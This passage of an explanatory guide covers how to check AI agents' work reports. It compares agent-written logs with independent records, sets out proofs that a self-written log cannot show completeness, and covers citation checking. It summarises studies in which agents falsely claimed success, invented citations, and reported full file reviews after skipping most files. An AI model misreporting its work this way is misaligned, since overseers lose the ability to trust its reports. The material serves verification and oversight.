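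The most convincing test used 84 new runs of three harnesses with GPT-5.5 as the agent's model. The researchers fixed every comparison rule before the runs began, and the harnesses could not write to the outside log or reach the model by another route. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations: all 19 fabrications, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 omissions. It raised no false alarms on the 84 clean records. It flagged all 84 when the researchers paired each one with the log of a different run, so the rules were not too loose to detect a mismatch.

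An earlier test found 109 of 115 alterations, but its false-alarm rate is less reliable. The comparison flagged 37 of 115 clean records when it used only the exemptions the researchers had named in advance. It flagged one after they added more exemptions, some of which they wrote after seeing the records.

The outside log also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. When a model requested several tool calls in one reply, the widely used harness SWE-agent rejected the reply and prompted the model for a single call, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. The saved records omitted 37 of the 412 tool calls that GPT-5.5 sent through SWE-agent, affecting 19 of 28 runs. At least 35 of the missing calls had been rejected and never ran, but an investigator reading the saved records could not have learned that the agent had attempted them. Most harnesses kept more accurate records. Of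 365 unaltered records, 33 had errors that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

Giving the model readers the outside log didn't help them name the fault. Their success rates on the primary runs changed by about two points or less. The benefit came from comparing the two records mechanically, which a general instruction to "review the logs" might not achieve.

The outside log can show that the agent wrote "All 1,200 March invoices reconciled", but it can't show that the sentence is true. If the sentence were false, a reliable harness would still record it, and the two logs would match. The checker still needs the posting journal and the other business records to test what the agent reported.

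A harness could also give the model a false tool result and write the same result in its own record. The messages in the outside log would then contain it too. Dai and colleagues created this situation, and it occurred in 11 runs. The log of programs exposed the false result in all 11 because it held the real outcome of each test.

Whoever operates the outside log could rewrite it. The researchers also checked it against the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs, and every copy matched. All these results come from short programming tasks, and nobody has repeated them on accounting work.

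### Why one writer's log can't support a claim about every action

The experiments show that readers often miss omissions. Zhao proves something stronger about claims that every action complied with a policy: if the only log comes from the party being checked, no amount of careful reading can support the claim. The proof assumes the following:

- The audited party is the agent together with the team that runs it. It writes its own records and may sign them. It may leave out an action, but it never records an action that it didn't take.
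- An independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately records whatever passes through it. The audited party can't alter or forge its records.
- A complete record contains every event of its kind in the period.
- A decision rule is sound if it uses only the records, returns "supported" only when the claim is true, and returns "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

Suppose the company claims that every posting the agent made on April 6 followed the payables procedure. The checker has only the run record, which shows 40 compliant postings. The agent may have made only those 40, or it may also have made a 41st that broke the procedure and is missing from the record.

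The run record is identical in both histories, so any rule that reads only this record must give both the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the only sound verdict is "undecidable". By Zhao's Lemma 1, a sound rule must return "undecidable" whenever two histories leave the same records and the claim is true in one and false in the other.

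Corollary 1 covers the case where, in every history, the agent could have taken one more action that violated the policy without changing the independent records the rule reads. A sound rule can then never return "supported". If the claim is already false, that verdict is wrong. If the claim is true, the agent could have committed one more such violation, and the audited party could have left it out of its log. The claim would then be false but the records would be the same, so Lemma 1 applies.

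A 41st posting would appear in the accounting system's journal, so the checker could use the journal to tell the two histories apart. This works only if the journal is complete and the agent can't bypass it. If the agent could also write directly to the database beneath the accounting system, the checker would again be unable to rule out a hidden posting. Zhao notes that these results give only necessary conditions, so an independent record doesn't guarantee a verdict of "supported".

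#### An unchanged log can still be incomplete

Companies often present signatures and hash chains as proof that a log is trustworthy. A signature shows who signed an entry and that nobody has changed it since. In a hash chain, each entry includes a short fingerprint of the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks the link to the next one. The log's owner could change an entry and rebuild the chain, but another party can detect this if it kept a copy of an earlier fingerprint, called a checkpoint.

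All of these measures protect the log's integrity (its entries have not changed) but don't establish its completeness (it contains every event). If the harness never wrote an entry for the 41st posting, the signatures still verify, the chain is still unbroken and the checkpoint still matches. By Zhao's Corollary 3, sealing the audited party's own entries can't justify "supported" when a violation could be missing from the independent records.

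Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to a harness and made the harness write false records during its runs. It omitted a reply in 14 runs and fabricated a statement in another 14. The hash chain still verified in all 28 runs, but comparing the records with an outside log exposed the falsification every time.

Current guidance relies heavily on logging. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to log an agent's inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning, and asks deployers to make the logs tamper-evident. A detailed log is easier to check, and tamper-evidence discourages later edits, but a log that meets both requests can still leave out an action.

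#### One violation is enough to contradict

Contradicting a claim takes much less evidence. Suppose the procedure requires an approval for every posting. An accurate journal shows a posting by the agent, and an approval log that is complete for the relevant period contains no approval for it. The agent must have made the posting without approval, so "contradicted" is correct in every history that fits these records, even if many other records are missing (Zhao, Proposition 1).

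Under the assumption that the audited party never invents an action, a violation that appears only in the agent's own log is enough to contradict the claim. But the tests by Dai and colleagues include a harness that fabricates entries, and a software bug could presumably do the same. A cautious checker should therefore look for the violation in an independent record too. Dropping the assumption wouldn't weaken Lemma 1 or its corollaries, because it would only add more histories that fit the same records.

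Records the agent did not write can also be inaccurate. Mail gateways lose entries and clocks drift, so the checker should find out whether the journal or gateway had an outage on April 6 before treating a missing entry as proof that an event did not happen.

### Choosing a second record for each kind of action

Zhao recommends naming a second writer for every class of consequential action and routinely comparing its record with the agent's. The invoice agent takes three kinds of action in the company's systems, and it also calls a model:

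| Action | Second record | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Opening orders and delivery records | Access logs of the purchasing and warehouse systems | Whether the agent compared what it opened |
| Posting corrections | Posting journal of the accounting system | Whether the amounts are right |
| Emailing suppliers | Delivery log of the mail gateway | What the notices promised, unless the gateway keeps the text |
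| Calling the model | The model provider's stored copies | Whether what the model wrote is true |

For each record, the checker should ask who can change or delete it. An agent that controls a mailbox may be able to delete messages from its "sent" folder, so the mail gateway's log is safer. The agent also needs its own account in each system. If clerks post corrections under the same account, the checker can't tell from the journal which postings were the agent's.

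A company that can't arrange all of these records at once should probably start with those for postings and emails, because postings change the accounts and emails reach people outside the company. It could accept "undecidable" as the verdict on some claims about which documents the agent opened.

Many business systems already keep such logs, so much of the work is getting access, keeping the logs long enough and matching their entries to the agent's. Logging the model traffic requires new software, but Dai and colleagues found that it delayed each call by only about a millisecond. Their stored logs took up 2.78 times the space of the run records, mainly because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the researchers kept every version. The content needed for the comparison took up 1.08 times the space of the run records.

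Some actions reach services that the company doesn't run, such as a bank or a freight carrier. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's request sign a receipt for it, encrypt the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public log. Neither the agent nor the company running it can forge the receipt, because neither has the service's signing key.

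In Figuera's tests on a laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and produced 467 bytes. If every system took part, the invoices would require about 3,680 receipts: three documents for each of the 1,200 invoices, plus 40 postings and 40 notices. Creating them would take less than two seconds of computing, not counting the time to send them to the public log, and they would take up about 1.7 megabytes.

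Receipts alone don't solve the completeness problem. An action that reaches no participating service leaves no receipt. The operator of the public log could also return ten receipts when twenty exist, and all ten would pass every check. Figuera suggests publishing receipts in several independent logs or having the owner search the whole log. A more basic obstacle is that services have little reason to issue receipts, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero.

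A second record also creates a second copy of sensitive information. A full log of the invoice agent's model traffic would contain every invoice it read, including suppliers' bank details and employees' names. *Towards ProofWeave* (Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) warns that agent logs may retain passwords and personal data when a hash or a protected reference would be enough. Its system keeps raw prompts and complete model responses out of the evidence log by default. The paper estimates that this would cut storage for one example project from 0.79 to 0.15 mebibytes, though these figures were calculated, not measured. It acknowledges that the log can't prove every event was reported.

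Zhao likewise advises keeping only the fields that the decision rule needs, with limits on who can see them and for how long. This risks removing a field that a later claim depends on. The mail gateway can show that the agent notified each supplier by keeping only the recipient, the time and a message identifier that links the email to a correction. But someone has to read the notice to find out whether it promised a refund. A hash could confirm that a copy is genuine, but the checker would still need the copy. The company could keep the 40 notices in a restricted archive until the check is finished, and keep the delivery log longer.

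## Checking that reported actions happened and cited things exist (existence)

To check that something happened, the checker starts from the claim and looks for the event. For each correction the invoice agent reported, the checker looks for the matching entry in the posting journal. As in an audit that starts from recorded sales, this reveals invented actions but not unreported ones.

Tracing requires a list of separate items. "40 discrepancies corrected" doesn't identify any single correction, so the checker takes the invoice number, account and amount of each one from the run record. Comparing totals isn't enough, because a journal with 40 postings could include one correction twice and omit another.

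In the invoice case, the journal has a posting for each of the 40 corrections, made on April 6 under the agent's own account. This supports the claim that the ledger holds them. The postings carry 40 different supplier numbers, but the mail gateway's delivery log shows only 38 notices. The gateway had no outage that day and its log is complete, so the log contradicts the claim that every supplier received a notice. A checker who read only the run record would have missed this, because the record shows 40 calls to the mail tool, each of which returned "queued".

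### What has to match

The same approach works for most things an agent reports or cites:

| Claim | Trace it to | Details that must match | What a match leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent did something with a tool | The call, its recorded result, and the system it was meant to change | Tool, target, time and outcome | Whether it was the right thing to do |
| The agent changed a file | The file at the stated location, and the commit (a saved set of changes) | Path, version and changed lines | Whether the change works |
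| The agent sent a message | The delivery log | Recipient, time and message identifier | What the message said |
| A source says something | The source itself | Title, authors, date, identifier and passage | Whether the source is right |

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) proposes automating the first step for tool calls. The harness makes each call and signs a receipt containing the tool's name, the time, and fingerprints of the input and output. The model doesn't have the signing key, so it can't produce a valid receipt for a call that never happened. If it cites a receipt that doesn't exist, a program can detect this immediately. The receipts are only as trustworthy as the harness, and the checker must still confirm that the call was of the right kind, since a valid receipt for reading the ledger doesn't support a claim to have changed it.

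An agent's request to send a message is weak evidence that the message was delivered. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes four Claude models that tried to send about 300 emails to charities and game journalists over two weeks. The models had invented most of the addresses, and only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

### Ten announced fixes

A small study from October 2026 shows how much the result of checking a claim about a file depends on the exact test. In *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, Lei and Lei (2026) rechecked announcements on AITRAP, a live platform where 19 AI agents work on a shared collection of problems. A coordinating account announces that it has fixed a fault, often with the word "PASS". Its 179 announcements from August 31 to October 12 contained 18 distinct claims of a fix. Ten concerned a change to a particular file, so Lei and Lei could compare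 them with the code. The other eight were about how the system behaved.

| Check | Claims that passed |
|---|---|
| Someone last modified the file at or after the time of the announcement | 7 of 10 |
| The claimed pattern, such as an input check, is in the claimed file | 6 of 10 |
| The pattern is anywhere in the searched code | 8 of 10 |
| The announcement names both a file and a pattern to look for | 8 of 10 |

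The timestamp check is poorly designed. People and agents normally fix a fault before announcing the fix, so a correct fix fails the check unless someone edits the file again. Any later edit, even an unrelated one, makes the file pass. One of the seven claims that passed named a file that didn't contain the pattern. A better check would search the version history for a change made between the fault report and the announcement, and read that change.

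The pattern check is more informative, but its 40% failure rate doesn't measure how often fixes were invented, because the patterns in all four failed claims existed somewhere. Two were in a different file from the one the announcement named. A third was in a file with the right name, but in a directory outside the search. Lei and Lei list the claimed file itself among the places where the fourth pattern exists. They couldn't reconstruct why their check had failed that claim, so they labeled the failure "not reproducible".

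A wrong location still matters, because the next agent that relies on the announcement will open the wrong file. But the study can't show whether the fix went into the wrong file or the announcement named the wrong file.

The sample was also only ten claims, so the 95% confidence interval around the 60% pass rate runs from 26% to 88%. Lei and Lei were checking their own platform, and one of them operates the account that made the announcements, so it is unclear how far the results describe an autonomous agent. They read the code without running it, so the six successes show only that a pattern was present. The unexplained failure is a good reason to write down the exact search, including its directories, before running it.

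### The right version and the right date

A real result can describe an older state of its subject, as in Yang and colleagues' case of a fix written after the changes had merged. The checker should therefore record the version and date as part of the claim.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Actions with Receipts* that a citation and an execution log can both be valid and still come from different runs or different versions of a source. They propose a receipt that ties each claim to the exact passage, the version of the source the agent read, and the steps it had taken up to that point.

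The checker needs to confirm that the claim is true of the version the agent used, and that the agent used the right version. If the invoice agent had read version 3 of the payables procedure when version 4 was in force, it could have quoted a real rule accurately and still applied the wrong one. Lawyers have the same problem with court decisions. A brief can describe a real case accurately, but a later court may have overturned it. Hicks (2026) explains in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that looking up the citation won't reveal this. The lawyer needs a citator, a service that tracks how later decisions treated a case.

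The checker tests what accountants call cut-off, which is whether each posting is recorded in the right accounting period. Each of the 40 postings shows the date the agent made it and the period it belongs to. A correction made on April 6 could fall in either March or April, depending on how the agent entered it. The checker reads both fields and finds that all 40 postings are assigned to March. The checker also records when the check was done, because a clerk could reverse a posting the next day.

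### How often agents report actions that didn't happen

An airline's agent tells a customer that a $686 refund has gone to their card, but the database has no record of it. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this "false success" and measured it on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. A program grades each task by comparing the final state of the database with the correct one, so what the agent wrote doesn't affect the result.

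Of 9,876 runs by eight models, 1,730 failed. In 616 of the failures (35.6%), the agent's last message claimed success. This share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. It was close to half in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the result. Agents might falsely claim success less often when someone else can check, but Advani warns that one set of tasks with 15 false claims isn't enough to establish this.

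These are shares of failures; false successes make up 6.2% of all runs. Advani identified false successes by combining a failed outcome with phrases such as "has been processed", so some may involve an action that happened but was wrong or incomplete. A manual check of 200 failures agreed with the labels 91.5% of the time.

Advani also examined AppWorld, where agents handle tasks in simulated apps for email, shopping and payments. Among 1,879 failed runs in which the agent explicitly reported a status, it reported success in 75.8%. The figure covers only two agent designs and old models such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3. Runs that falsely claimed success tended to contain many calls that read information and none that changed anything. This pattern is still useful to a checker, who can first look for a call that could have performed the claimed action, such as paying a bill.

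More recent agents did well in *CodeActionBench* (2026), which had them write code to control a robot and checked their claims against an independent verifier's results. Three agents claimed success 126 times, and 120 of those claims were correct (95%). Advani used a different measure, and the two results are closer than they seem. If every successful run on tau2-bench ended with a claim of success, about 93% of the success claims there were also correct. The share of success claims that are correct is more relevant to someone reading a work report, because they know that the agent claimed success but not whether it failed.

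### Cited sources that don't exist

When an agent cites a source, it claims that the source exists and that it says what the agent attributes to it. Courts have begun to ask filers to check both. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a change to court rules requiring filers to verify that their legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

A working link doesn't prove that the cited source exists. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, GPT-4o invented 35 of 176 citations. It gave DOIs (permanent identifiers for publications) for 33 of them, and 21 of those DOIs led to real but unrelated articles. Real author names don't prove it either. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of papers on computing education, describes an invented reference that credited four prominent scholars with a paper they never wrote. The checker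 therefore has to compare the cited title, authors and year with the record that the link opens.

A cited link may be broken because the agent invented the address or because a real page has disappeared. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) looked up broken links in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Across ten models and research agents, 5 to 18% of the cited addresses didn't work, and 3 to 13% had no archived copy either. A missing copy is strong evidence that a page never existed, but not proof, because the archive doesn't hold every page. When the researchers gave three models a tool for this check, the share of broken links in their answers fell below 1%.

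*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the largest count of invented references in research papers. The researchers compared 111 million references in 2.5 million papers with large bibliographic databases. Some real references fail to match because of formatting errors or obscure sources, so they counted only the increase since language models came into wide use. They estimate that the four collections they studied gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming that the trend up to August continued. By August, the rate was 0.21% of references on the biology archive bioRxiv and 1.91% on SSRN, an archive for social science and law. Journals caught few of the invented references, as 85.3% of those in a set of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints were still there in the published versions.

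Other counts of invented citations are also rising. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), a study in *The Lancet* found an invented reference in one of every 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) analyzed 100 invented citations in 53 papers, about 1% of those the AI conference NeurIPS accepted in 2025. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented citations at three language-technology conferences over two years, with half of those papers at the most recent meeting.

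AI fabrications in court filings may have started to decline. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database held 2,334 cases in November 2026, including 462 from the first quarter of that year, 435 from the second, 376 from the third, and 117 so far from the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools.

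Part of this decline may disappear as more cases are added to the database. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that the database held 712 cases at the end of December 2025. The quarterly figures put the number of cases from before 2026 at about 944, so more than 200 of those must have been added later.

The evidence on models is also mixed. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) had eight generations of ChatGPT models draft legal documents. The share of case citations that were invented or carried the wrong case name fell from around 25% in early models to 1.23% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% in GPT-5.1, the newest model they tested. If better technology explains the decline in 2026, the cause must be models newer than GPT-5.1 or tools that look up each case.

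### Real sources that don't support the claim

As invented cases become easier to catch, subtler errors make up more of the problem. In February 2026, a US appeals court remarked that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or misstatements of the law (quoted in Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*).

*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) measured how often agents answering open biomedical questions cited papers that don't exist, and how often they cited real papers that don't support the claim. Only 0.7% of the agents' 4,863 citations led to no paper. Of the papers that existed, 15.9% failed to support the claim according to one AI judge, and 10.6% according to another. Checking only that the papers exist would not catch these failures.

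In one of Jeong's cases, an agent wrote that a vaccine was about 91% effective and cited an identifier that belonged to an eye study. The figure was roughly correct, and the agent had named the right trial in its text. A bad citation doesn't make the claim false, so the checker should record separate verdicts for the citation and the claim.

Liu and colleagues' categories of legal error work well as a sequence of checks on any source. The checker asks whether the source exists, whether the name and the identifier belong to the same source, whether the page number is right, whether the quoted words appear there, and whether the source supports the point. A database lookup can settle the first two, but the other three require the source's text, and the last also requires somebody to understand it.

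That last judgment is hard to automate. In *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability*, Chen, Yu and Wang (2026) gave an AI agent 2,335 claims, each with its evidence, and asked whether the evidence supported the claim, contradicted it, did neither, or was mixed. The agent agreed with the existing labels on 67.6% of the claims. It did worst when the evidence was mixed, matching 44 of 192 labels. Agents' citations often fall into this group, because a source may support half of a sentence without covering the rest.

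## Checking that nothing was left out (completeness)

To find out whether the invoice agent missed anything, the checker must start from a list the agent did not make and look for each entry in the agent's work. The document intake system logs every invoice that reaches the company's mail system. The log has 1,230 invoices dated in March and received by April 5, but the agent's list has only 1,200. The checker matches the two lists by supplier and invoice number and finds 30 invoices the agent never opened. This contradicts the agent's claim to have reconciled all the March invoices.

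Checking a sample from the agent's own list could not have revealed the 30 missing invoices, because they weren't on it. If the checker had picked 200 of the agent's 1,200 invoices at random and traced each one to its order and delivery record, all 200 might have passed. Even checking all 1,200 might have found nothing wrong.

### Start from a list the agent did not make

Auditors sometimes get the direction wrong too. ACCA lists drawing sales samples from ledger reports among the common deficiencies in the audit work it reviews, and suggests drawing them from sales orders or till rolls instead. The PCAOB says the relevance of evidence depends partly on whether the auditor is testing for understatement or overstatement.

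The independent list can also have gaps. The intake log would not include invoices that a supplier mailed on paper or sent to a buyer's personal address. The checker can look for these by searching the warehouse records for March deliveries with no matching invoice, or by asking the largest suppliers for a statement of what they billed.

It's also important to compare the entries, not just the totals, since one missing invoice and one duplicate would cancel out. A program can compare every entry, so sampling is unnecessary. The PCAOB gives effective automation as one reason to test all items.

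If no list exists, a rough idea of the expected size still helps. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a model judge (an AI model that decides whether work meets its requirements) checking an agent's database work. The judge looked up the company's real tables, which had 300,024 and 240,124 rows, found that the agent had analyzed an invented table of 12 rows, and scored the run 25. In another trial, the judge was told beforehand that the work was complete. It noticed that the data looked like a sample but never compared the sizes, and it scored the run 95.

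### Inputs, findings and requirements

"Nothing was left out" can mean three different things, and each needs its own starting point.

| Claim | Where the check starts | Result for the invoices |
|---|---|---|
| The agent examined every input | The intake log | The agent never opened 30 of 1,230 invoices |
| The agent reported every finding | Planted errors or a second search, because no complete list of discrepancies exists | A second search finds six more discrepancies |
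| The agent met every requirement | The task contract | Two suppliers received no notice |

An agent can skip inputs without noticing. In a case from *Reflect, Revise, Reuse* (2026), an agent had to add up the prices of the three most expensive items in a 20-item shopping cart. It scrolled through only part of the cart and answered 2,657, but the correct total was 13,186. The remedy was to keep a list of the items seen and continue until the list matched the expected count.

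An agent can examine every input and still not report every problem in it. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested older open-weight models on program files with different numbers of security flaws. In files written in C, Llama-3.3-70B found 94% of the flaws when each file had one, but only 46% when each had nine. Gupta, Pushkar and colleagues, in *MultiVulnBench*, call this tendency "count bias". An invoice deserves a second look even if the agent has already reported an error in it, because it may contain others.

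An agent can miss requirements even when every step it takes looks reasonable. *StructAgent* (2026) describes an agent that had to fill in 21 conference locations in a spreadsheet and declared the job done after eight. An automatic check of all 21 cells rejected the claim, and the agent finished the table. *DevicesWorld* (2026) distinguishes false completion claims where the agent omitted a step, such as sending a required reply, from those where it did a step wrongly.

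Agents often already have the evidence that a requirement is unmet. In *RUIBench* (2026), where coding agents controlled robots, Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1% of its failed episodes and Codex in 70.9% of its own. A fresh model judge that saw only the final images the agents had already received recognized 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's.

### How often agents skip files without saying so

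Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how often agents skip part of a review and what they tell the user afterwards. An overclaim is a report of work that the agent's own run record shows it did not do. Their test suite, OverclaimBench, has five file-review scenarios:

- a security audit of a billing service (100 files)
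- a review of an infrastructure configuration (100 files)
- a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files)
- a review of mathematical proofs (240 files)
- a plan for a software team's next round of work (519 files)

The prompts were neutral and asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review. Each scenario's files fit within every proprietary model's context window, so lack of room doesn't explain why those models skipped files.

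The researchers ran eight proprietary models in their vendors' own command-line tools and four open-weight models in Claude Code. Each model attempted each scenario 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code scenarios. This left 1,140 runs.

A program counted a file as touched if at least one line unique to that file had reached the agent. This rule is lenient, since a file can have hundreds of lines, but agents still left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). For each of these runs, a model judge, Claude Opus 4.8, compared the agent's final message and saved report with the list of untouched files.

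| Outcome | Runs | Share of the 774 incomplete runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | – | 32.4% |
| Falsely claimed a full review | 409 | 52.8% | 58.2% |
| Did not mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| Admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% | 76.8% |

The false claims and silent reports, which Smyth and colleagues call misleading, together account for 80.4% of the incomplete runs. Someone who has only the work report can instead start from the 988 reports that mentioned no gap, of which 622 (63%) came from runs that had skipped at least one file.

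Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read all 240 in full. Claude Opus 5 reported reading all 221 files of the payments service, "not a sample", but it had never opened 46 of them, including the file with the only planted defect that its review missed.

Every model misled the user in more than half of its incomplete runs, from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Opus 5's misleading reports all contained an explicit false claim, whereas Grok-4.6 was silent in 65.9% of its incomplete runs and made a false claim in 9.8%. Claude Fable 5 touched every file in 47 of its 100 runs, the most of any model.

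Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that touched every file (58.2% against 32.4%). These figures pool all five scenarios, so some of the difference may come from the mix of scenarios in each group. The mix partly explains the high miss rate among agents that admitted a gap in their review, since many of those runs were proof reviews, where the defects were hard to spot.

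In a more direct comparison, agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had fully read and 1.8% of the others. Agents still missed some defects after reading the evidence. In some runs, they restated a faulty step of a proof in its correct form and then certified the proof.

These rates don't apply to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues built the scenarios to demand thorough reading, after simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behavior. They also developed the scenarios mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. When the model judge classified each incomplete run eight times, all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of those runs. The judge was consistent, but it could have repeated the same mistake each time.

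#### Dividing the work among subagents

A subagent is an agent that another agent starts and gives part of the job. To test whether subagents help, Smyth and colleagues did 1,200 further runs with six models, requiring subagents in half of the runs and prohibiting them in the other half.

With subagents, 195 of 600 reviews were incomplete, down from 342, and agents reported 69.6% of the planted defects, up from 49.9%. But 93.8% of the incomplete reviews were misleading, up from 80.7%.

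Despite that increase, the number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183, because far fewer reviews were incomplete. Honest admissions fell proportionally more, from 66 to 12. Requiring subagents therefore improves the work, but readers of an incomplete review are less likely to be warned.

#### Selective reading can be legitimate

A human expert who is asked whether a payments service is ready for release might not read all 221 files either. The expert would probably concentrate on the code that moves money and search the rest for known problems. An agent that does the same may be working sensibly.

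Smyth and colleagues accept this, so they count a file as touched once the agent has read a single line of it. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent read less than half of the lines, and none of these runs counted as misleading. An agent that skipped files and said so didn't count as misleading either.

The objection is stronger when an agent searches files without opening them. If it searches all 221 files for a dangerous command, it sees only the lines that match. The rule isn't lenient for such an agent, because a file with no match counts as untouched even though the search covered it.

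The agent can still avoid a misleading report by describing what it did. In one run, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read about 100 files in full and searched the other 120 or so for four named kinds of problem. Selective reading may be a good method, but the agent shouldn't claim to have read files it never opened.

### When an unmentioned gap is a false claim

The reports that don't mention what was left out are harder to judge because each sentence in them may be true. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service. It had, but it never opened 85 of those modules, and compiling a file doesn't show the agent what is in it. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it had "cross-checked" 240 proofs after opening 21 of them.

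A workable rule is that an unmentioned gap counts as a false claim if the request covered the missing item, or if the report's wording would lead a reasonable reader to think the agent had examined it. The agent's intent doesn't matter. In OverclaimBench, the prompts also asked how the agent had scoped its review, so a report that didn't mention the gap failed to answer a direct question.

Under this rule, an unopened file is not always a gap. If the company had asked only about invoices above $10,000, the agent could ignore the smaller ones without mentioning them.

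The invoice report includes the line "All 1,200 March invoices reconciled", so leaving out 30 invoices contradicts an explicit claim. The verdict would be the same without the word "All", because the company asked for every March invoice.

A disclosure is useful when it identifies what the agent didn't examine. In one proof review, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line. It named a group of 113 unread proofs as "the main gap in what I'm telling you". A person could then read those proofs or send the agent back to them. A reader can't act on a general warning that "some items may have been missed", especially if it appears in every report.

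Models still differ widely in how often they disclose that a search may be incomplete. *MExAS* (2026), a test of exhaustive searches through large document collections, examined the final messages of 300 runs. In 184 of the 200 runs with OpenAI's Codex, the agent did not acknowledge that its search might be incomplete. Claude Opus 5.5 acknowledged this in 72 of its 100 runs and mentioned a limitation of its method in another 27.

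An agent that skips some inputs and says so has reported honestly, but its work is still incomplete. The checker should therefore record separate verdicts on whether the agent examined every input and whether it disclosed any it skipped.

### Estimating what was missed by planting known errors

Nobody has a complete list of the real discrepancies in the invoices, but the checker can plant known errors, called seeded defects, and count how many the agent finds.

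For example, the checker copies the March invoices and changes a price or quantity on 20 of them, each by enough to create a difference of more than $5. The agent then works through the copy without access to the real ledger or email. If it reports 15 of the 20 planted errors, its estimated detection rate is 75%.

Twenty errors are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 51% to 91%, so the agent may miss anywhere from about 9% to 49% of discrepancies. At a detection rate of 75%, the 40 discrepancies in the agent's report would imply a total of about 53 (40 / 0.75), with a range from about 44 to nearly 80 at the ends of the interval.

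The estimate also depends on planted errors being as hard to find as real ones. A price changed from $10 to $10,000 would be too easy to spot. Smyth and colleagues checked their planted defects by giving a model only the relevant files. The model had to report the defect when it was there and report nothing once they had removed it. This is a good way to confirm that an error can be found, but it doesn't show that the error is typical.

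If the checker plants several errors in one invoice, count bias could make the agent look worse than it would with one error per invoice. Errors planted only in the agent's list of 1,200 invoices would test whether it notices discrepancies, but not whether it receives every invoice. Planting them in a copy of the mail system tests both.

This method measures how the agent performs on a repeat run, which may differ from what it did on April 6. An agent that recognizes the test may also work more carefully than usual.

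### Estimating what was missed by comparing two searches

Another method uses only real discrepancies. A second agent, running a different company's model, searches the same 1,200 invoices without seeing the first agent's results. It finds 30 discrepancies, and 24 of them are among the 40 the first found.

| | Second search found it | Second search missed it |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent found it** | 24 | 16 |
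| **First agent missed it** | 6 | Unknown |

The two searches found 46 different discrepancies (24 + 16 + 6). If the checker confirms the six new ones against the orders and delivery records, they are enough to disprove the implied claim that there were no discrepancies beyond the 40.

The overlap also gives an estimate of how many discrepancies both searches missed. The first agent found 24 of the 30 discrepancies in the second search, or 80%. If it found 80% of all discrepancies, then the 40 it found imply a total of 50. The general formula multiplies the two counts and divides by the overlap, which gives 40 × 30 / 24 = 50. Together the searches found 46, so about four remain unfound.

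Biologists use capture-recapture to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and later count how many animals in a second catch have marks. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* dates the method's use in software inspections to 1992. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) derives the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, the formula for two people inspecting the same code.

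The formula assumes that the searches are independent, meaning that finding a discrepancy in one search doesn't change the chance of finding it in the other. It also assumes that all discrepancies are equally easy to find. Small samples can bias the result, so El-Emam and Laitenberger recommend Chapman's version, which adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end. For the invoices, it gives (41 × 31 / 25) − 1, or 49.8, so the correction makes little difference.

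False findings raise the estimate. A study of a computer-checked mathematics project, *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), shows why. If one list is perfect and only half of the other's entries are genuine, the estimate is twice the true total. If three of the second agent's six new discrepancies turned out to be false, its count would fall to 27 and the estimated total to 45.

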